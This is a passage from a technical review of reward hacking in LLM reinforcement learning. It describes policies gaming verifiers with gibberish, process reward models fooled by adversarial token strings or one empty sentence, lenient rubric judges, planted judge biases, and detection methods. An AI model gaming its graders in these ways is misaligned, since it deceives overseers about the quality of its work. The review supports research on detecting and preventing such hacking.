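| The same model, fine-tuned | 73 | 62 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 18.8 | Yes |
| general-verifier | 90 | 86 | 5.9 | 18.1 | 7.7 | No |
| xVerify-3B | 90 | 78 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | No |

Accuracy did not predict which verifier would fail. The policy gamed only the fine-tuned DeepSeek model, whose precision and recall fall between those of the off-the-shelf version and those of the other two verifiers. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the failure either, because one of those two, general-verifier, is also fine-tuned.

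The direct test was a better but incomplete guide. The off-the-shelf model accepted twice as much gibberish as the fine-tuned version, yet the policy used gibberish only against the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the off-the-shelf model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same starting policy found exploits in the fine-tuned version. Chance may also have affected which exploits the policy sampled.

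Part of the fine-tuned model's weakness may also come from its prompt. Huang and colleagues gave the off-the-shelf model only the two answers to compare and told it to reject nonsense such as a random string. Their prompt for the fine-tuned model included the question and left out that instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question makes judges much harder to fool.

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4% of empty symbols in Huang and colleagues' test, but about half of the blank spaces and full stops in Zhao and colleagues' multi-subject test. Differences in prompts and problems could also explain this gap. A judge's robustness figure therefore applies only to the prompt used to measure it. Size is not a reliable defence either, since the mathematical version of the same 72-billion-parameter model accepted 12.0% of all bad answers, compared with 1.2% for the general version.

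The xVerify models were far harder to fool than the other models in the table. They are discriminative verifiers, which output a verdict directly, whereas the others are generative and write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues argue that this reasoning gives a bad answer, such as the curly bracket, more chances to influence the verdict. When they trained a policy with xVerify-3B as the second check, the training reward never exceeded GPT-4o's by more than 0.004. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, reached 21.7% by step 550, the last step they report.

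This is encouraging evidence for discriminative verifiers, but it comes from two models by one group, and those models also had different training data. The policy also did not game general-verifier, which is generative. A fairer test would train the same base model on the same examples in both formats.

### Scoring every step of the reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In principle, this should make it harder to earn a reward for bad reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models from the Skywork and Qwen families in three ways.

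They first edited existing solutions and measured how the scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rephrasing a solution lowered the average score by only 0.01 to 0.02, as it should. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer fitted, lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.85 but Skywork's by only 0.45. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question lowered the scores by just 0.32 and 0.20. (The paper's text describes Skywork as reliable on this last test, which is hard to reconcile with that average.)

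Adding an unfounded assumption to the reasoning lowered the scores from Qwen by 0.78 and those from Skywork by 0.15. Skywork's smaller drop is partly defensible, because it estimates the chance that a solution will reach the right answer, and an assumption that changes none of the calculations may barely affect that chance.

Tiwari and colleagues then used the reward models' gradients to search for a string of tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions. A 100-token string raised the smaller Skywork model's average score on eight flawed solutions from 0.237 to 0.954. The same string raised the average on eight solutions to other problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork model gained at most 0.07 on the other problems, and the Qwen model's score fell from 0.287 to 0.245. The strings typically contained connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

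The Qwen model's resistance probably comes from how the researchers combined its step scores. They used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution, so extra text cannot outweigh a bad step.

Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only the process reward. When the smaller Skywork model provided the reward, it rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy on the same problems peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

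The reward model that best resisted the direct attack was the easiest to game in training. The attack could only add text to a flawed solution, while the policy could leave the solution out and write a sentence with no wrong step, so that its lowest step score was high.

The Skywork policy did write full solutions, so Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of its reward came from style. Its average reward on problems from the 2025 AIME rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after. When they rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the reward fell to 0.472. That drop of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gained in training. The remaining 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems had hardly improved.

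In the first test, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered Skywork's score by only 0.02. That test used the larger Skywork model and the training run used the smaller one, so the comparison is imperfect. But the result fits the idea that style can have little effect on a reward model's scores for typical responses and still raise its scores for responses that a policy has optimised.

These runs are also a hard test of process rewards. The policy could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so GRPO had hardly any correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy might have improved for a while before it found an exploit.

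### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Testing every candidate reward model in a full training run is expensive, so developers often choose one by its benchmark score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the most widely used benchmark. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. The best model scored 84.1%.

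Malik and colleagues also measured what these scores predict. In one experiment, they used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. In another, they used each of 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, had studied the same question with the first RewardBench. They trained ten reward models from the same base after randomly flipping different shares of the preference labels. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and used it to score policies optimised against the other nine. Shang and colleagues instead used 13 existing reward models to train four small language models with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO.

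The table shows the reported correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the true quality of the result. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relation. Pearson correlations compare the values themselves, while Spearman correlations compare only their order.

| Source | Reward models | Optimisation | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | Pearson 0.87 |
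| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Flat for scores from 49.8 to 68.5 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Spearman 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Spearman 0.61 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | Spearman below 0.4, sometimes negative |

A reward model's accuracy predicts results better when the model is used to choose among samples than when it is used for training. By the formula given earlier, choosing the best of 16 samples moves the output only about 1.8 units of KL divergence from the starting policy, so the reward model scores responses that the starting policy already produces fairly often. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further.

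Another result from Wen and colleagues supports this explanation. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive when measured on pairs of a middling and a poor response. For PPO, accuracy on pairs of a top and a middling response was more predictive, probably because the policy's responses improve during training and the reward model then has to distinguish between good ones.

The correlations in Wen and colleagues' experiments may also be higher than a developer should expect. Their ten reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in the number of random label errors in their training data. Publicly available reward models also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make, which an accuracy score doesn't capture. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training.

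In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, very low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results. Above that range, the match between the reward model and the policy mattered more than the benchmark score. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training and above 60.3 after the best run. But several reward models with top benchmark scores brought little or no improvement because they came from a different base model than the policy. Results also dropped when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the reward model itself.

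Accuracy also counts mistakes that have little effect on training. Suppose a policy's responses to a prompt have an average proxy score of 0.5, and the reward model gives a good response 0.2 and a bad one 0.3. This counts as an error, but both responses score below average, so training makes both less likely. If the scores are 0.7 and 0.8 instead, training reinforces the bad response more than the good one. Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore harmless errors like the first. This usually improved its predictions, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

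Some reward model errors can help training. Suppose the best response to a prompt is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy is much more likely to produce the mediocre response than the best one. Shang and colleagues showed that training on these true values can make the policy settle on the mediocre response for a long time. A policy trained on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 reaches the best one sooner.

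They found a similar effect when training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier, giving half the reward for each could teach the policy only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both. When the policy initially met the two constraints about equally often, either reward scheme tended to work well.

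## How rubric scores from a judge are gamed

The reward in that last experiment, which gave half the points for each of two constraints, was a very small rubric. Developers use longer ones to train models on tasks without an answer key, such as medical advice. Each prompt has its own list of criteria, often about 25 of them, and each criterion has a weight. A judge reads the response and gives a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion, and a program combines the verdicts into a pointwise reward. (A judge can also use a rubric to compare responses, for example in a tournament.) The usual formula is a weighted sum:

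reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here w is the size of a criterion's weight. The verdict v is 1 if the response includes something it should include or avoids something it should avoid, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | 5 | 5 |
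| Suggests paracetamol instead | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lists signs of internal bleeding | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Explains why the drugs interact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Avoids telling the person to stop taking warfarin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reward | | 15/20 = 0.75 | 20/20 = 1 |

The long answer also claims that paracetamol is safe at any dose, which is false and dangerous. No criterion covers doses, so even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly gives this answer the higher reward. A careless judge may also award the 2 points for any explanation of the interaction, even a wrong one.

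### A judge that gives credit too easily

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the judge's errors separately from omissions in the rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of three frontier models from different families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but the policy never trained on the panel's verdicts. On the starting model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both domains.

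Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, this exploitation rate is 40%. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

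Part of the rise may be due to chance rather than exploitation. A judge's verdicts vary somewhat from one checkpoint to the next, and these chance changes make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. But the rewards also diverged. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising, while the reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.246 to 0.379 at step 250 and then fell to 0.360 by step 450.

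HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, gave a similar result. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. By these scores it lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper reports 25%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

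A language model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a response that met only part of the criterion, such as one that gave two examples when the criterion asked for three. In 35%, it credited something the response only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of what the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

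### A rubric that leaves out what matters

To study rubric omission, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the stronger judge and compared its answers to 500 prompts with those of the base model, meaning the model before this training. The panel judged each pair both with the rubric and without it. On the 432 prompts where both methods produced a winner, the panel preferred the trained model 86% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the base model 82% of the time without it. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures, 85.8% and 78.4%.)

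The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics give 90.2% of their weight to criteria for what a response should contain and only 8.6% to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers contained more false claims mainly because they made more claims overall. Among answers to the same prompt, those that satisfied more content criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the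 proportion of their claims that were false was no higher.

However, the prompt for the comparison without the rubric was not neutral. In it, the judges were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible, but they closely describe how the trained model had changed, so a plainer prompt might have produced a smaller preference for the base model.

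On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. This may be because the answers to these prompts grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the small drop consistent with HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding errors. That explanation is less likely, because neither the training nor these ratings used those rubrics.

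A better training judge reduced the drop in the overall rating but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

A rubric can also reward a false statement. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question required the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no trials of preventing infection. On one criterion, the rubric gave full credit for the answer 0.0%, as if a lack of trials showed that the drug had no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

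### How much the weighted sum contributes

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) disputes that missing criteria cause the decline and attributes much of it to adding up the points. Under a weighted sum, a response can make up for omitting the most important advice by satisfying several easy criteria. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the change of about one point caused by a harmless paraphrase.

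After training, the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the type of rubric used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians. Those criteria include, for example, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

Combining the criteria differently in the reward, with their wording unchanged, made the second fall smaller. The final score was 34.9 when the policy had to satisfy every criterion in a group to earn that group's points, and 36.7 when the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score. Under the original weighted sum, the score was 27.1 even when answers were made 42% shorter, so length alone does not explain the decline.

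These changes recovered only about a third of the loss, so the weighted sum is only part of the cause. The researchers note that no criterion forbade burying the main advice or recommending a needless test, the kind of omission that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly removing criteria during training to try to make the remaining flaws harder to exploit.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, suggests why scoring with a weighted sum of rubric criteria leads to longer answers. The sum rises with each additional criterion an answer meets, while a single overall score may stop rising once extra details no longer change the judge's assessment.

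### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, a diagnostic that requires no judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it would write if given the rubric.

The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each of these responses with and without the rubric:

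gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write this way without being given the rubric. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap in log probability is about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to about −0.11.

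This works because the policy can follow a rubric much better when it sees the rubric than when it has to learn it through rewards. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel scored responses written with the rubric in view between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while ordinary responses never scored above 0.38. The responses written with the rubric therefore gave the researchers a fairly stable target.

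In all four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Quantities that both rise early in training often correlate, so the timing of their peaks, which were within 100 steps of each other, is more informative. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward was still rising at or near the end and gave no reason to stop.

The practical benefit was modest. Across three sizes of medical policy, stopping training when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's reward on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when training stopped at the peak of the training reward.

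The diagnostic can detect when training stops teaching the policy to satisfy the rubric, but it can't detect flaws in the rubric itself. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept moving towards zero until the last checkpoint, even though judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the base model.

### Biases planted on purpose

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to know which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a single known bias in each training run. Their environment, CHERRL, computes

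training reward = score from an ordinary judge + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The first score stands in for true quality. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, with one of four features rewarded in each run.

They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the average bonus and the feature's frequency in high-scoring responses had both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs.

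| Training data | Rewarded feature | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Praise for its own answer | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Praise for its own answer | 478 | 0.53 |

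The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a value below 1 means it was less common in successful ones. Features with low ratios took longer to exploit, perhaps because training for good answers initially discouraged them.

Six runs are too few to establish this explanation, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that two runs showed no hacking because the rewarded features, polite closings on VerInstruct and the special format on HealthBench, were rare. On HealthBench, the policy also began exploiting the favoured words earlier when the bonus was larger, at step 70 with a bonus of 1 compared with step 133 with a bonus of 0.3.

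Once hacking began, most features spread quickly. The three-part format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder for the model to write. When asked for each feature, the untrained model produced the three-part format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

Learning to exploit the planted bias also reduced the policy's gains from training. Its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but only to 43.2 with a bonus for polite closings, and it fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

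### Finding the start of hacking automatically

Wang and colleagues also built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model with tools for searching training logs. It receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus or the ordinary judge's separate score. The agent compares early and late responses to look for a suspicious change, then searches the steps in between to find when it began.

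The best version of RHDA found hacking in all six runs and was off from the reference step by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where the change was gradual. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, was off by an average of 33 steps using the same underlying model, so RHDA's specialised method probably helped. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning at 16 fixed points, failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs.

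RHDA was better at finding when the behaviour changed than at identifying the bias. On HealthBench, for example, it labelled the preference for particular words as "length inflation", although its evidence included the right phrase. The test couldn't measure false alarms because the researchers left out the two runs without hacking, so every run in it contained hacking. RHDA examined completed logs, so the results do not show how early it would raise an alarm during training.

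### When the reference is also a model

All the reference scores in these studies come from language models, which may share the biases of the judges they are meant to check. Using several models does not necessarily solve this. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed with one another more often, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change.

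The choice of reference can also change the result greatly. In the science runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs, while another such judge preferred it in 90.3%. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the answers written to exploit them and the judge's scores the same, and changed only the setup of the model that decided whether those answers were dishonest. The measured exploitation rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the setup.

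Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against about 3,200 expert verdicts on individual criteria in each domain. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on the criteria experts marked as met and those they marked as unmet, where 100 is perfect. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports treating it as the weaker judge.

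But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel, so when the panel rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B has credited, experts might side with either. The exploitation rates of 15–28% in its runs are therefore hard to interpret. The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds, but this holds only if the panel members rarely make the same mistake. The check also used responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from a policy trained to satisfy a judge.

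*Health-SCORE* (2026) describes a larger check from HealthBench, in which GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the average agreement among physicians in five of seven subject areas, across 60,896 examples. GPT-4.1 also graded the HealthBench results in Mahmoud and colleagues' first experiment, so this finding makes the late decline under GPT-4o-mini more credible.

Two of the CHERRL researchers graded responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the ordinary judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were not independent experts, but CHERRL depends less on independent expert grading because the researchers know which feature they rewarded and can search for it in the text.

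Experts can also correct the rubric itself. In *ClinAlign* (2026), training with physician-edited rubrics gave better results than training with the machine-written drafts. Calibrating a judge's verdicts cannot reveal a missing criterion, because the experts assess only the criteria already in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' conclusion that training made the answers worse overall is based only on language models' judgments, because no experts compared the trained model's answers with the base model's.

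## Rewards from comparing two responses

A judge with a rubric usually grades one response at a time, but a comparative reward is based on comparing a response with at least one other. The main methods compare each response with an answer fixed before training, a single response from the policy's current group, or all the other responses in that group.

### Measuring a score against a reference

The simplest method needs no new judge. Fu and colleagues, whose policy got worse once its proxy reward passed about 6, propose Preference As Reward (PAR). For each prompt, the model from before reinforcement learning writes a reference response. An ordinary reward model scores the reference and the policy's response separately, and the reward is the logistic function of the difference:

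reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − s_ref)))

Here s is the score of the policy's response and s_ref is the score of the reference. With several references, PAR averages the results, although one reference worked about as well as ten. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, so the reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference.

This keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and makes each further point of score worth less. A response that ties with its reference earns 0.5, and one that scores 2 points higher earns 0.88. A lead of 4 points earns 0.982, and a lead of 6 earns 0.998. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted preference matched the verdicts of another language model, DeepSeek-V3, up to about 0.8. When the predicted preference rose above that, the actual win rate dropped. Because PAR caps the reward at 1, a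 policy can gain at most about 0.2 beyond that point.

PAR does not change which response to a prompt ranks higher. A trick that raises the score still raises the reward, but by less and less as the score climbs.

Each policy was trained with PPO for one pass through the data, and DeepSeek-V3 then compared its responses with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The policy trained on the raw score won 0.4% of comparisons because its output had degenerated, while the policy trained with PAR won 75.4%. The next best method, which rescales rewards by the lowest and highest seen so far, won 70.9%. The paper claims a lead of at least 5 points, but these figures give 4.5. In a second pass, PAR's win rate held up while those of the next two best methods fell.

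PAR's advantage disappears when each method's best checkpoint is compared instead of its last. The best checkpoint had a length-corrected win rate of 70.5% with the raw score and 69.4% with PAR. So PAR prevented a later collapse but did not produce a better policy, and a developer who knew when to stop training could have done as well without it. PAR did not always prevent the collapse, since the policy began to game the reward towards the end of a run with Llama3-8B on another set of dialogues.

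Experiments support the choice of the logistic curve. A curve that rose slowly at first and then levelled off abruptly did worse, as did curves applied to the raw score without a reference. Fu and colleagues also offer a proof that the logistic function gives the least noisy updates among similar curves. The proof appears to be wrong, because the logistic function of half the difference meets the same conditions and gives a smaller value for the quantity they minimise.

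With GRPO, they saw no reward hacking even without PAR, and they attribute this to how GRPO normalises rewards. This normalisation can't be a general protection, since policies trained with GRPO exploited the verifiers of Huang and colleagues and the process reward models of Tiwari and colleagues. GRPO also undoes much of PAR's effect, because dividing by the standard deviation widens small gaps between rewards again.

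### Showing a judge both texts

PAR compares two scores, but its reward model scores each response separately. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at ByteDance in which the reward model is a language model that takes the question, the policy's response and a fixed answer, called the anchor, as a single input. Its probability of answering "yes" or "no" indicates which of the two answers it rates higher. Before training, the starting model writes several answers to each prompt, and a pointwise reward model picks the best one as the anchor.

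A judge that compares two texts can be influenced by which one comes first, which is called position bias. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare pairs of creative texts, showing each pair in both orders. It gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time, while a judge without position bias would have done so half the time.

The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge gives the first text a 70% chance of being better even when the two are identical. The policy's response gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, and the average is 0.5, the correct score for identical texts. Xu and colleagues use this average as the reward. When training the judge, they also show it both orders of every pair and penalise inconsistent answers.

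Swapping the order corrects the average, but it can't recover information that the judge didn't use. On prompts unlike its training data, the ByteDance judge agreed with human labels 74.4% of the time in one order and 70.5% in the other. Averaging the two orders gave 74.4%, the same as the better order alone. A pointwise reward model reached 70.9%. On RewardBench, the pairwise and pointwise models did about equally well.

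Xu and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with PPO. It scored 52.3 overall on internal tests with the pairwise method and 50.9 with ordinary PPO. Results on public benchmarks were mixed, with a gain of 3 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and a loss of 1.5 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. The researchers attribute the better reasoning mainly to less reward hacking, but they report no measurement of hacking in either run. The pairwise judge was also more accurate on two of their three test sets, and that alone could explain the gains.

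The quality of the anchor affected the results too. In tests on a smaller model, the final score was 39.2 when the anchor was a single random sample, 41.7 when it was the best of 30 samples, and 41.2 when it was the best of 50. The researchers think the score fell after 30 because the reward model that picked the anchors became unreliable at the extreme, which would be over-optimisation by best-of-n sampling. The differences are small, however. Using the worst of five samples as the anchor gave 40.1, still better than a random sample, which the researchers attribute to its more consistent quality across prompts.

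### A reference from the policy's own group

A fixed reference becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once nearly every response beats it, nearly every reward is close to 1, so the rewards do little to distinguish the best responses. Jia and colleagues at Alibaba therefore developed Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), which samples a group of responses from the current policy, picks one at random as a temporary reference, and has a judge compare the others with it.

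The judge is a generative reward model trained for Chinese creative writing. It writes criteria suited to the task before its critiques, and ends with two scores between 0 and 10. BRPO uses only which score is higher. The judge can vote several times on the same pair, and the reward is

+1 if the response scores higher than the reference in every vote, and −1 otherwise

BRPO uses this reward directly as the advantage. It does not subtract the group's mean or divide by the standard deviation because, according to Jia and colleagues, the advantages already average zero.

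That is nearly true with a single vote. The reference is a random member of the group, so any other response is equally likely to be better or worse than it. Ties count as −1, which pulls the average slightly below zero.

With two or more votes, the claim fails. Suppose response A beats response B in any one vote with probability p, and the votes are independent. When B is the reference, A wins both votes with probability p², so its expected reward is 2p² − 1. When A is the reference, B's expected reward is 2(1 − p)² − 1. The average of the two is

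−2p(1 − p)

which is zero only if the judge always gives the same verdict. For two equally good texts, p is 0.5 and the average is −0.5. When one text wins 90% of votes, it is −0.18. More votes make the problem worse, and with four votes the average for equally good texts is −0.875. Position bias has a similar effect if the votes use different orders. A judge that always prefers the first text would split its two votes on every pair, and both texts would get −1, whereas averaging the votes would count the pair as a tie.

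An average below zero mainly adds noise to the updates and doesn't by itself push the policy in the wrong direction. The practical effect may have been small, since Jia and colleagues list a two-vote version separately from their main model and its results were almost the same.

Even with one vote, the rewards within a group can be far from balanced. Almost every response gets +1 if the reference is weak, or −1 if it is strong. BRPO discards the most lopsided groups, such as groups of 16 in which at least 13 responses get the same reward. In the remaining groups, a response's reward can still depend on which reference it happened to be compared with.

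### What the writing experiments measured

Jia and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with no instruction tuning. They trained one, called Writing-Zero, using BRPO with the pairwise judge, and the other using GRPO with a scalar reward model, which gives each response a single number. They repeated the comparison with an in-house model that had already learned to follow instructions, and called the pairwise version Writing-R1.

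| Starting model | Training | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | Scalar reward, GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | Pairwise judge, BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| In-house model | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| In-house model | Scalar reward, GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| In-house model | Pairwise judge, BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

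The two tests rank the methods differently. On WritingBench, a public benchmark, the scalar method scored higher with both starting models. Jia and colleagues reject one of those scores, 8.87, as inflated because they saw that policy's responses turn into gibberish early in training. If they are right, the benchmark can't be trusted to detect this kind of failure. The collapse also counts against the suggestion by Fu and colleagues that GRPO's normalisation prevents reward hacking.

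The in-house test, which favours the pairwise method, also has weaknesses. The grader is another scalar reward model, which Jia and colleagues trained on human preferences for responses to the same 211 prompts that make up the test. They say it agrees well with human judgments but give no figure. The grader did give a low score to the gibberish that WritingBench rewarded.

People judged only the models trained from the in-house model. On 166 prompts, they rated Writing-R1 better than its scalar counterpart 28 times, equal 120 times and worse 18 times. If there were no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would still occur nearly one time in five. The improvement over the in-house model before training was much clearer, with 47 responses rated better and 13 worse. Nobody reported a human comparison for Writing-Zero, where the measured gap between the two methods was largest.

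The claim that Writing-Zero resists reward hacking rests mainly on the length of its responses and of the explanations attached to them. Policies trained on creative writing often add a passage explaining how well the text meets the request, because reward models favour such passages. Writing-Zero's responses were 31% shorter on average than those of the policy trained on the scalar reward, and its explanations were 86% shorter. Explanations made up about 4% of Writing-Zero's text, compared with 22% for the scalar-reward policy.

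These measurements cover only two known tricks and would not detect a new one, such as the habit Baldo and colleagues found of putting the same word in every story. The paper's sample responses also suggest that the pairwise reward did not remove the known tricks. Two of the three Writing-R1 samples still end with a numbered explanation of the text's merits.

The pairwise judge did this well even though it was less accurate than the scalar model, so this is another case where accuracy on fixed pairs did not predict the result of training. On pairs of creative and cultural texts, the judge picked the response that people preferred 57.5% of the time and the scalar model 64.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Taking a majority of eight votes raised the judge's accuracy only to 59.2%. The scalar model had learned from 200,000 preference pairs and the judge from about 10,000, and the researchers had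 to stop training the judge early.

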